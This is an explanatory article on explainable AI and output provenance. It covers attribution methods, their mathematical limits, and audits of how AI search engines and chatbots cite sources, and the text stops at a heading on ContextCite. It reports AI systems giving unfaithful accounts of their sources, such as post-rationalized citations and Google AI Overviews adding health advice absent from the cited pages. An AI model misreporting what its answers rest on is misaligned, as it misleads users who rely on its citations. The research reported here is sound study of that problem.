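# Explainable AI and the provenance of model outputs

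## The different questions about where an output came from

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that develops explanation methods, which are procedures that produce a human-readable account of why a model gave a particular output. In early systems this was mostly a matter of record-keeping. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on rules written by people and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks contain no such rules, so an explanation method for a neural network has to reconstruct or estimate what happened.

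People still expect the result to settle questions about an output's provenance, meaning the system, input, documents, training data and computation it came from. But these questions vary. A lawyer wants to know whether an answer rests on the court judgment it cites, while a novelist wants to know whether a paragraph came from her book. A method that answers the lawyer's question may be useless for answering the novelist's.

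### How data, prompts and documents enter an output

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Kimi K2, a language model that the company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion of them. Training sets their values. The developer chooses a loss function L, which measures how badly the network does on an example, and looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples z₁ to zₙ as small as possible:

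θ = arg min (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Nobody can solve this directly for a large network, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each parameter. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

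Every training example changes the same parameters, and the changes add up. The finished parameters hold no link back to the examples, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of data provenance in language models. The amount of data makes tracing harder still. FineWeb, a single public dataset of web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens.

The network computes its output from its parameters and the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, but the prompt does not change the parameters. Many systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Those documents can shape that answer, but the model does not retain them afterward. So when a model outputs the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany", it may be drawing on a document retrieved a second ago,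 on web pages that shaped its parameters months earlier, or on both, and the sentence reads the same in every case.

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts all these influences into one expression, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). This is the probability of output y given the user's input x, external material E such as retrieved documents, the model M, the training set T, and the parameters θ produced by training on T. A question about where y came from is a question about one of the terms after the bar.

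### Four questions and the methods that address them

Asking where an output came from can mean asking which system produced it, which part of the input the system used (including any documents in the prompt), which training data the output depends on, or which internal computation produced it.

To identify which system produced an output, Pang and colleagues' formula ranks a list of candidate models by how probable the output is under each. It then selects the top-ranked model, even if the true source is missing from the list.

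The remaining three questions belong to research communities that developed separately, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the communities' methods share the same few techniques. One is to remove something and see how the output changes. Covering a patch of a photograph with a grey square, retraining a model without one example and switching off a neuron all do this, though they require different amounts of computation and different kinds of access. Another is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel or a neuron, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in it. A third is to try many combinations of present and absent parts, fit a weighted sum to the results, and use each weight as an attribution score, a number for how much one source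 contributed.

| Question | Family of methods | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which system produced the output? | Detectors and likelihood comparison; watermarks and signed records | The text alone for some detectors; the candidate models' probabilities for likelihood comparison; the producer's cooperation beforehand for watermarks and signatures |
| Which part of the input did it use? | Feature attribution, which scores parts of an input by their effect on the output; context attribution, which does this for passages in a language model's prompt | The ability to rerun the model on altered inputs; for gradient methods, its parameters |
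| Which training data does it depend on? | Training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on the output; text search, which finds candidates only | The training data; for attribution, also the parameters and gradients, or the means to retrain |
| Which internal computation produced it? | Component attribution, which scores neurons, layers or other internal parts by their effect on the output | The parameters and the intermediate values during a run |

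In practice, which question gets answered often depends on the right-hand column. Someone outside the company that runs a closed-weight model, whose parameters are secret, can do little more than rerun prompts. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model's internals, but its developer may still withhold the training data, which leaves the novelist no better off.

Answering one question also doesn't answer another. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose feature attributions show no reliance on a sensitive characteristic. An auditor who used only those attributions would have passed the model, but examining its components reveals neurons that encode a biased pattern.

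The table leaves out the easiest explanation to get, the one the model writes itself, such as a citation or a paragraph of reasoning. It requires no special access to the model and can be offered as an answer to any of the four questions. But one needs other methods to check whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did and doesn't merely sound plausible.

### Dependence, support and resemblance

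Even after we settle which question we are asking, "this came from that" can mean three things. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that distinguishes them. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers Berlin and cites two documents from its prompt. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 mentions Berlin's nightlife.

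Suppose the model had learned the answer in training and would have given it without either document. Document 1 *supports* the answer because it contains evidence for it. Document 2 only *resembles* the answer, because it shares wording with it but offers no evidence that Berlin is the capital. An output *depends* on a source if it would have been different without that source, so this answer depends on neither document but on training text that the user never sees. If the model had instead taken the fact from document 1, the answer and the citation of document 1 could have looked the same, so reading them more carefully can't show whether the answer depends on that document.

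Conversely, an answer can depend on a document that doesn't support it, for example when the model misreads it and states something the document doesn't contain.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formally distinguishes support from dependence. Support, which the paper calls "corroborative attribution", is a relation between two texts. The same sources would support a sentence whichever model produced it, so checking support gives no information about how the model arrived at the sentence. "Contributive attribution" is dependence on training data, and it compares the model with a counterfactual one trained without the source.

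Their scheme is less strict about resemblance. Its tests of support include exact match, which checks whether a stretch of the output appears word for word in a source. But if the stretch is the single word "Berlin", the night-life document passes. Matching words takes little computation and is useful for finding candidate sources, but checking whether a source backs the claim takes a further step.

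A model's output can show the same confusion. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report that a small open model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The prompt also contained the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they pasted four words of the model's answer into that summary and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

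Dependence is also vague, because someone must decide what counts as a different output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If training without some source would have produced "3,475,000 meters", only the wording would change, so on a test of meaning the source made no difference. If it would have produced "At least 3,000 kilometers", the precise claim would be lost, so the source did contribute. Most training data attribution avoids this decision by measuring the change in loss, which can be large even when the meaning stays the same.

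### The removal test and redundancy

The definition of dependence suggests its own test: take the source away and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this ablation, whether they remove a part of the input, of the training data or of the model. In its simplest form the score of a source s is

P(output with everything present) − P(output with everything except s)

The test needs a sound comparison run, which is harder to set up than it looks. Khan and Bhuyan ran a version of their experiment in which they pasted words into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited the edited passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, but it cited the passage in 100% of the same cases when nothing was pasted in. The high rate came from the way they picked the passages. Their advice to report what happens without the edit applies to any test that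 edits an input and counts changes.

A worse problem is redundancy. Suppose a prompt contains two memos that each say a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the model has no other way of knowing this. Suppose also that it answers "Thursday" with probability 0.95 when it has both memos, 0.94 when it has only one, and 0.05 when it has neither (the numbers are invented). Removing either memo alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, so by the simple score neither memo matters. Removing both lowers it by 0.90, because the model needs at least one of them to answer reliably.

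The standard fix is the Shapley value, from game theory, which adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Memo A contributes 0.89 if it comes first (from 0.05 to 0.94) and 0.01 if it comes second (from 0.94 to 0.95), for an average of 0.45, and memo B gets the same. This divides credit more fairly, but the scores don't show whether either memo would have sufficed or both were needed. Suppose one memo said that the meeting is on the day of the audit and another said that the audit is on Thursday, so that the model needs both. If the probability is 0.95 with both memos and 0.05 with one or neither, each memo again scores 0.45. Removing the memos singly and then together does distinguish the two cases, but the number of subsets grows as 2ⁿ for n sources, from 32 for five documents to over a million for twenty.

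Real systems show the same pattern. *CUE-R* (2026), a framework for measuring how each retrieved document affects an answer, includes a test with two supporting documents, and removing both did far more damage than removing either one alone. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long documents that repeat the same fact in several places, and discusses EVICT, a system that masks the region of a page that a model cites and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, EVICT withholds it, on the theory that the model wasn't using the evidence. EVICT's developers concede that duplicated evidence causes false alarms. They also advise against the test for questions about charts, where answers that stay the same after masking are mostly correct.

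What a language model learned in training can also duplicate a source, and editing the prompt can't remove it. If both documents are removed from the Berlin example, the answer will still be Berlin. So if the output changes when a source is removed, and doesn't change in a proper control, it depended on that source. If the output stays the same, the source was unnecessary given everything that remained, but the model may still have used it.

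Removing a document from a prompt takes only one more run of the model, whereas removing a training example means training the model again. Retraining takes too much computation at any substantial scale, so methods of training data attribution mostly estimate the result of a removal without carrying it out.

### Preserved history, inferred history and verification

All of this is inference after the fact, but a system can also keep track of sources while it produces its output. Hohensinner and colleagues call this provenance-preserving attribution, and they call searching for sources once the output exists provenance-inferring attribution. They say that when the second kind relies on a web search for pages that agree with the answer, it simulates a trace by supplying justifications.

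They count retrieval-augmented generation as provenance-preserving because the system records which documents it put in the prompt. This is too generous, since the record shows only that the documents were available to the model. In the Berlin example, document 1 was in the prompt, but the answer did not depend on it. Finding out whether an answer depended on a document still requires a test.

In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of provenance in one small pipeline. They trained a simple network to predict which passengers survived the Titanic. For passenger 436, a training data attribution method ranked passengers 234, 775 and 262 as the most influential training examples. A second tool, which logs every change to the data during preparation, then showed that passenger 234's age was missing from the original file and that a script had filled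 in the median. Anyone can check this change by rerunning the script. Missier and colleagues guess that the three passengers may have ranked highest because of similar age or sex, but they leave validating the ranking to later work.

An explanation of that kind may well be right, and one way to verify it is to compare it with a known correct answer. Worledge and colleagues note that judging whether an attribution is correct requires some ground truth. For training data, the obvious test is to leave the example out, retrain the model, and see whether the output changes. This is usually too expensive for large models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers do it on small ones, or plant a source whose effect they already know and check whether the method finds it. The comparison is worth making because some gradient-based feature attributions have done no better than random scores.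 However, success on a small model or with a planted source is only indirect evidence that a method works on a large model in ordinary use.

The other is a guarantee that holds even if the provider of the explanation is dishonest. Known answers are little help to a loan applicant whose bank gives her a list of the factors behind her refusal, because the bank chose the model, the explanation method and the list, and she cannot rerun any of them. Signed records and watermarks are meant to meet this stricter standard, but someone has to put them in place before the output exists. They can give her reason to believe that a record is unaltered or that a text came from a certain system, but even a genuine signature on the bank's list would not show whether those factors decided her case.

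## Finding which parts of the input mattered

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, called features, which may be the fields of a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The four dominant methods are gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values. All four compare the input with altered versions of it, and they differ mostly in how they alter it.

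### How the four methods work

Gradient saliency considers only tiny alterations. The score of feature i is the gradient of the output S(x) with respect to that feature:

∂S/∂xᵢ

For an image, software can draw the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with the most effect are brightest.

Measuring an input's importance by making tiny changes to it can miss a large effect. In a hypothetical credit model, the score rises by 0.01 for each thousand dollars of salary up to $50,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the gradient with respect to salary is zero because another dollar doesn't change her score. But with no salary, she would have scored 0.50 lower.

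Integrated gradients corrects for this by starting from a baseline x̄, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline salary of zero, the gradient is 0.01 for the first five-eighths of the applicant's path and zero for the rest. The average is 0.00625, and multiplying by 80 gives 0.50, the effect that the plain gradient missed. The scores of all the features add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

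With a baseline of $60,000, though, the model's output doesn't change anywhere along the path, so her salary scores zero. Both scores are correct, because her salary accounts for the difference between her and someone with no income but for none of the difference between her and someone earning $60,000. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states its baseline.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the model's parameters. It makes many altered copies of the input by changing fields or hiding words, and runs the model on each. Then it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weight of each field or word as its score. The scores are reliable only if the sum fits the outputs well. Because the copies are random, repeated runs can give different explanations if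 they use too few copies.

The Shapley value, which divided the credit between two memos in the meeting example, works for input features too. Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the model's output when it knows only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in the set S come before feature i, and the second is what i adds to S.

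Suppose a loan model gives an applicant 0.30 when it knows neither her salary nor her years at her address, 0.50 with salary only, 0.40 with years at address only, and 0.80 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Salary adds | Years at address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Salary first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Years at address first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
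| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Removing one feature at a time would have given 0.40 for salary and 0.30 for years at address, a total of 0.70. That total is too high because 0.20 of the rise appears only when the model has both features, so taking away either one removes it and it is counted twice. The Shapley value splits that 0.20 equally between the two features.

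Most models can't run with a field missing, so an unknown salary needs a substitute value. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, substitutes values from the training data and averages the results. Its baseline is therefore a population, and a bank's scores would change if it used only approved applicants as that population.

### Testing whether the scores depend on the model

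A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird, but this does not by itself show that the method works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that traces outlines without a trained model, produces a strikingly similar picture.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests that don't rely on how a map looks. The first replaces the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and recomputes the maps after each step. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant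 of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even after every weight was random.

With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several steps and the sizes of the scores kept much of their old ranking, but their signs became scrambled almost at once. This happens because the formula multiplies an averaged gradient by the input (minus the baseline), and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird.

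For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. They compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a method gives the same explanations after that change, its explanations didn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

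*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation, arguing that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. It uses composite images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, and compares networks trained on different objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The choice of images probably matters because the outlines and the evidence in a photograph of a single bird are in the same place, so viewers can't tell from a map which of the two it follows. Composite images also have a known correct answer, which ordinary photographs lack.

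Researchers still use the original check, which randomizes a model's weights to see whether the maps change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check doesn't justify that conclusion, because it only rules out maps that don't depend on the weights. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

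The usual way to test a ranking of pixels is ablation. Software blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first, and if the ranking is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, point out that when a classifier has to tell black cats from white ones, blacking out part of a black cat removes nothing and may even make the model more confident. The blacked-out images are also unlike anything in training, so a drop in confidence may only show that the image is unfamiliar to the model. In their experiments with a standard image classifier, an automatic detector told such images from ordinary photographs with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

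Their replacement, FUD, keeps the pixels that a method ranks highest and has an image generator fill in the rest with realistic content, steering the generator away from anything that would support the predicted class. The detector's score dropped to 0.69. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD replaced more of the image. For integrated gradients, a measure that equals 1 when confidence falls at every step rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

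FUD's more realistic images and smoother curves are improvements, but they don't show that it identifies the most faithful method, because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. The steering itself may lower the classifier's confidence, and this may account for some of the smoothness. FUD also takes a few seconds per image, whereas blacking out pixels is almost instantaneous.

### When methods disagree

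*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) includes a data scientist's account of two explanations of the same loan denial. The applicant's bankruptcy had a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had often encountered similar disagreements.

Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods on the same predictions to measure how much their lists of top features differed. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of features), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The data included loan applications, news sentences, photographs, and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with seven features.

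On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news sentences, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, was 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

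Some of these measures are stricter than others. One extra word at the top of a list shifts every other word down a place, so no positions match even though the lists are nearly the same. On COMPAS, any two top-five lists must share at least three features because there are only seven to choose from, so the somewhat better agreement on which features made the top five isn't very reassuring.

Some of the disagreement is also legitimate, because the methods can measure different things. The salary of $80,000 scored zero by one method and 0.50 by the other, and both scores were correct. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this if the first pair measures the effect of a small change and the second measures something closer to a contribution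 relative to a baseline.

This helps only people who know which comparison they want, and few of the practitioners seemed to choose on that basis. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of 14 (86%) had no principled way to resolve a disagreement. Seven used arbitrary rules of thumb, such as picking a favorite algorithm, and five didn't know what to do. In a separate exercise with COMPAS explanations, participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time, and some said they chose a method because it was newer or had better theory behind it.

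*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model reached its output. The approach also doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

### What a score cannot predict

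SHAP and integrated gradients attract people partly because they have better theory behind them, including completeness, which means that the feature attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich model classes, any attribution method that is both complete and linear, as these two are, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

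Their theorem concerns a question that people often ask of an attribution score: what happens to the output if this feature changes a little? An applicant may want to know whether a higher salary would help, or a hospital whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark. Anyone who answers from the score alone is running a test. The test has a sensitivity, the probability that it detects the behavior when the behavior is there, and a specificity, the probability that it gives the all-clear when it isn't. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. For any method that is complete and linear,

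specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the score is guaranteed to do no better than a coin. (Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.)

Suppose two models use salary as their only feature, and each outputs 0.30 for an applicant with no salary and 0.80 for one who earns $80,000. At $80,000, the first model's output is still rising with salary, while the second's peaked at $70,000 and is now falling. With no salary as the baseline, completeness requires salary to have an attribution score of 0.50 in both models, because that is the whole difference from the baseline. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a raise would help or hurt her. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalizes this. For any behavior near the input and any attribution score, they construct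 a model that has both by keeping that behavior near the input and changing the model elsewhere until it produces the chosen score.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't show that networks trained on real data do bend this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran an experiment on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether the attribution scores would have predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. On tables of data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, no method clearly beat chance.

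People rely on such scores for important decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial research in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. But effects in opposite directions can also cancel out and produce a value of zero.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path from the baseline, and the gradient doesn't capture these changes. Even with 200 steps along the path, the sum of the scores typically differed from the actual change in output by 47% of that change. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed cut the gap to 17%. Because integrated gradients isn't complete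 on this model, the theorem doesn't cover its use there.

Nguyen also found that the scores were useful, though escaping the theorem this way doesn't itself count in the method's favor. Removing tokens in order of their scores beat removing them in random order for 91% of the tokens being explained, and adding them back in score order beat random order for 78%. This is good evidence that integrated gradients can find words whose removal matters. It doesn't conflict with Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment, because removing a word is a far bigger change than changing a number by a tenth of its range.

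They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that differ in that respect. For the applicant, this means entering a few higher salaries and looking at the results. Counterfactual explanations also start from her question, and they search for a change that would reverse the decision.

### What counts as an input when a model writes text

A classifier takes one input and returns one output, so it is fairly clear what the scores explain and what can receive them. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

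p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". Integrated gradients produces two different attributions for "noir" from the same model and sentence, depending on which words can receive credit. If the prompt and the French words already generated can all receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to follow. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

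Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores should state five things, together called an attribution contract: which number the scores explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output is in question, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

The last of these made a measurable difference. Nguyen gave an open model 120 factual questions and computed the scores for short answers. On average, 29% of the total went to words the model had already written, and only 25% to the question. Another 10% went to the developer's standing instructions and 36% to formatting markers that carry no content. When Nguyen allowed credit only for the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed, and about half of the top five were different.

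Integrated gradients ranked the prompt tokens differently when applied to a token's probability than when applied to the logarithm of that probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, even though the two numbers always rise and fall together. At any single point, their gradients would put the tokens in the same order, but integrated gradients averages over a path, and the two averages weight parts of that path differently.

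Nguyen warns of the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarizes a report and adds a claim that isn't in it. An analyst computes attribution scores for the invented words, finds that the words just before them get most of the credit, and concludes that the report didn't contribute to the error. But the preceding words would score highly either way, because they help predict what comes next. To test whether a passage in the report contributed, the analyst has to hold the summary so far fixed and assign credit only to the report. Methods that score whole retrieved passages already restrict credit in this way.

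The percentages come from one method and answers of at most 16 tokens, and they could be quite different for long documents. Nguyen also doesn't say which contract suits which purpose. But the ambiguity comes from the way these models generate text, so a colored map over a prompt means little unless its maker says which text could have been colored.

### From input features to sources

All these methods estimate an effect, but one can also record the computation itself. *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI* (Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich, 2024) presents PXAI, a system that does this. As the model runs, PXAI stores every value and operation in a graph, with arrows showing which values went into which results. A user can follow the arrows backward from an output to find everything it was computed from, or forward from an input to find everything it could have affected.

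Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich use the graph mainly to save time. When an explanation method changes one feature, only the values that depend on that feature and feed into the output need recomputing. For one program that sorts documents by topic, changing the features one by one across the full test set would have taken more than 30 hours. Across their case studies, which included a small neural network for credit scoring, PXAI reduced such computations by up to five orders of magnitude.

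The graph is an exact record of provenance, but in a neural network it rarely narrows down which inputs mattered. If every input feeds into every neuron of the first layer, the backward trace from any output includes the entire input. PXAI then prunes the graph to the most important connections, which it identifies by removing connections and computing gradients. Its selection of important features therefore relies on the same kinds of estimate as the other methods.

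The trace also stops at the parameters, because the graph doesn't record how they were set. The other methods take the parameters as given too. They can show that a loan model gave weight to years at an address, but not which past loans led it to do so. Similarly, when a language model answers "Berlin" from memory, a high score for the word "Germany" in the question shows that the word affected the answer, but not where the model learned the fact.

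Feature attribution scores do not depend on whether the input is true. If a clerk enters an applicant's salary as $8,000 instead of $80,000, the method scores the $8,000. A large negative score for salary may well prompt the applicant to check that field, which is a real use of feature attribution, but she has to compare the field with her payslip to discover the mistake. She also has to trust the bank's score, which a dishonest provider can manipulate.

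## Checking whether the cited documents were used

When an AI search engine cites web pages in an answer, a reader can check whether the pages support the answer by reading them carefully. Checking whether the answer depended on the pages requires running the model again without them, which a reader usually can't do, so most audits of citations measure support.

### Measuring support

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced the two usual measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support:

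recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany:

precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement alone. P is the number that partly support their statement, where no single citation fully supports it but the statement's citations together do.

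Suppose an answer about cycling makes four statements and has five citations. The first statement, that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, cites one page for the heart claim and another for the cholesterol claim. The second cites a page that fully supports it, the third cites two irrelevant pages, and the fourth cites nothing. Only the first two statements are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support all or part of their statement, so precision is 60%.

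An answer needs both high recall and high precision, because each is easy to achieve alone. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision. A long answer with only one correct citation would have perfect precision but almost no recall. Liu and colleagues required support for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Their annotators found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% in four search engines from early 2023. Those systems are long out of date, but later audits still use versions of these measures.

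### What recent audits found

Two large audits in 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results, with very different results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April. They split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages it cited, and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the software retrieved didn't address another 7.0%.

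Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September. They estimate that only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check were supported by the cited pages. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

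Part of this gap probably comes from the questions, since Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational ones from a benchmark for medical AI. The counting method may also matter. If a cited page backs three of a sentence's four claims, checking each claim separately gives one failure in four, while checking the whole statement may give one failure in one. The checking software also makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments on 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the humans found support that the software had missed. The 56.7% figure already includes a correction for this.

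The supported share still differs from citation recall because it leaves out statements with no citation. Uncited factual claims made up another 20.8% of all statements. Counting them as failures would lower the supported share to roughly 40%, excluding statements whose cited pages the software couldn't read. Overviews were also least likely to cite anything when answering high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do the most harm; 17.6% of these had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

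An answer can be well supported by its citations and still be wrong, because it may accurately repeat a mistaken page. It can also state a true fact that its citation doesn't contain. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an Overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by physician-written criteria. Xu and colleagues found that support had little relation to the credibility of the cited sites.

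Chatbots' news citations often can't be checked this way, because the link doesn't lead to an article. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the day's top stories in Québec, with a source for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, they gave him 839 web addresses. Of these, 311 led to an article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

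The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied sourcing more broadly and found serious problems, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of 2,709 answers from mid-2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. This average doesn't describe any of the four assistants well, since the rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

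People often quote another figure alongside these, that AI search engines are wrong about news sources more than 60% of the time. It comes from a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which Columbia Journalism Review published as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. According to Techzine's *AI search engines distribute false info about news*, the researchers gave eight engines excerpts from articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. The test measures whether an engine can identify an article, which is a different skill from supporting a claim.

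The displayed citations also aren't a full list of the sources available to the model. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) draws this warning from earlier audits, one of which separated the pages a system apparently visited from the pages it cited. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, had better access than most auditors because users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated 171,264 conversations, including the search results behind the answers. Some claims in the answers matched pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. A match doesn't prove that the model used those pages, since it might have produced the same facts without them. But a test of only the cited pages could easily miss a page that influenced the answer.

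### Citations added after the fact

If a system searches for matching pages only after it has written the answer, its citations can't record what the answer depended on. A model that reads the documents first and writes its own citations at least could cite what it used.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites the documents it used. They gave Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations, real Google queries with five Wikipedia passages each. They took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each onto the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The pasted words added no facts, so a model that cites what it used should have ignored them.

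The new answer contained the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the following results cover only those cases. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that seems to match. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, and the documents behind ordinary answers have no planted phrases. A passage the model had judged relevant might also have contained real evidence. And they don't report how often a rerun with nothing planted would have cited the same passages, which is the control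 Khan and Bhuyan found so important.

The experiment didn't measure whether the answers came from memory. The model could have taken the fact from the original passage and then cited the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues accept that settling this would require looking at the model's internal states. They do show, for one model from 2024, that matching words can prompt a citation without adding any evidence. That is enough reason not to treat a model's citations as a record of what it used.

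### Testing dependence with ContextCite

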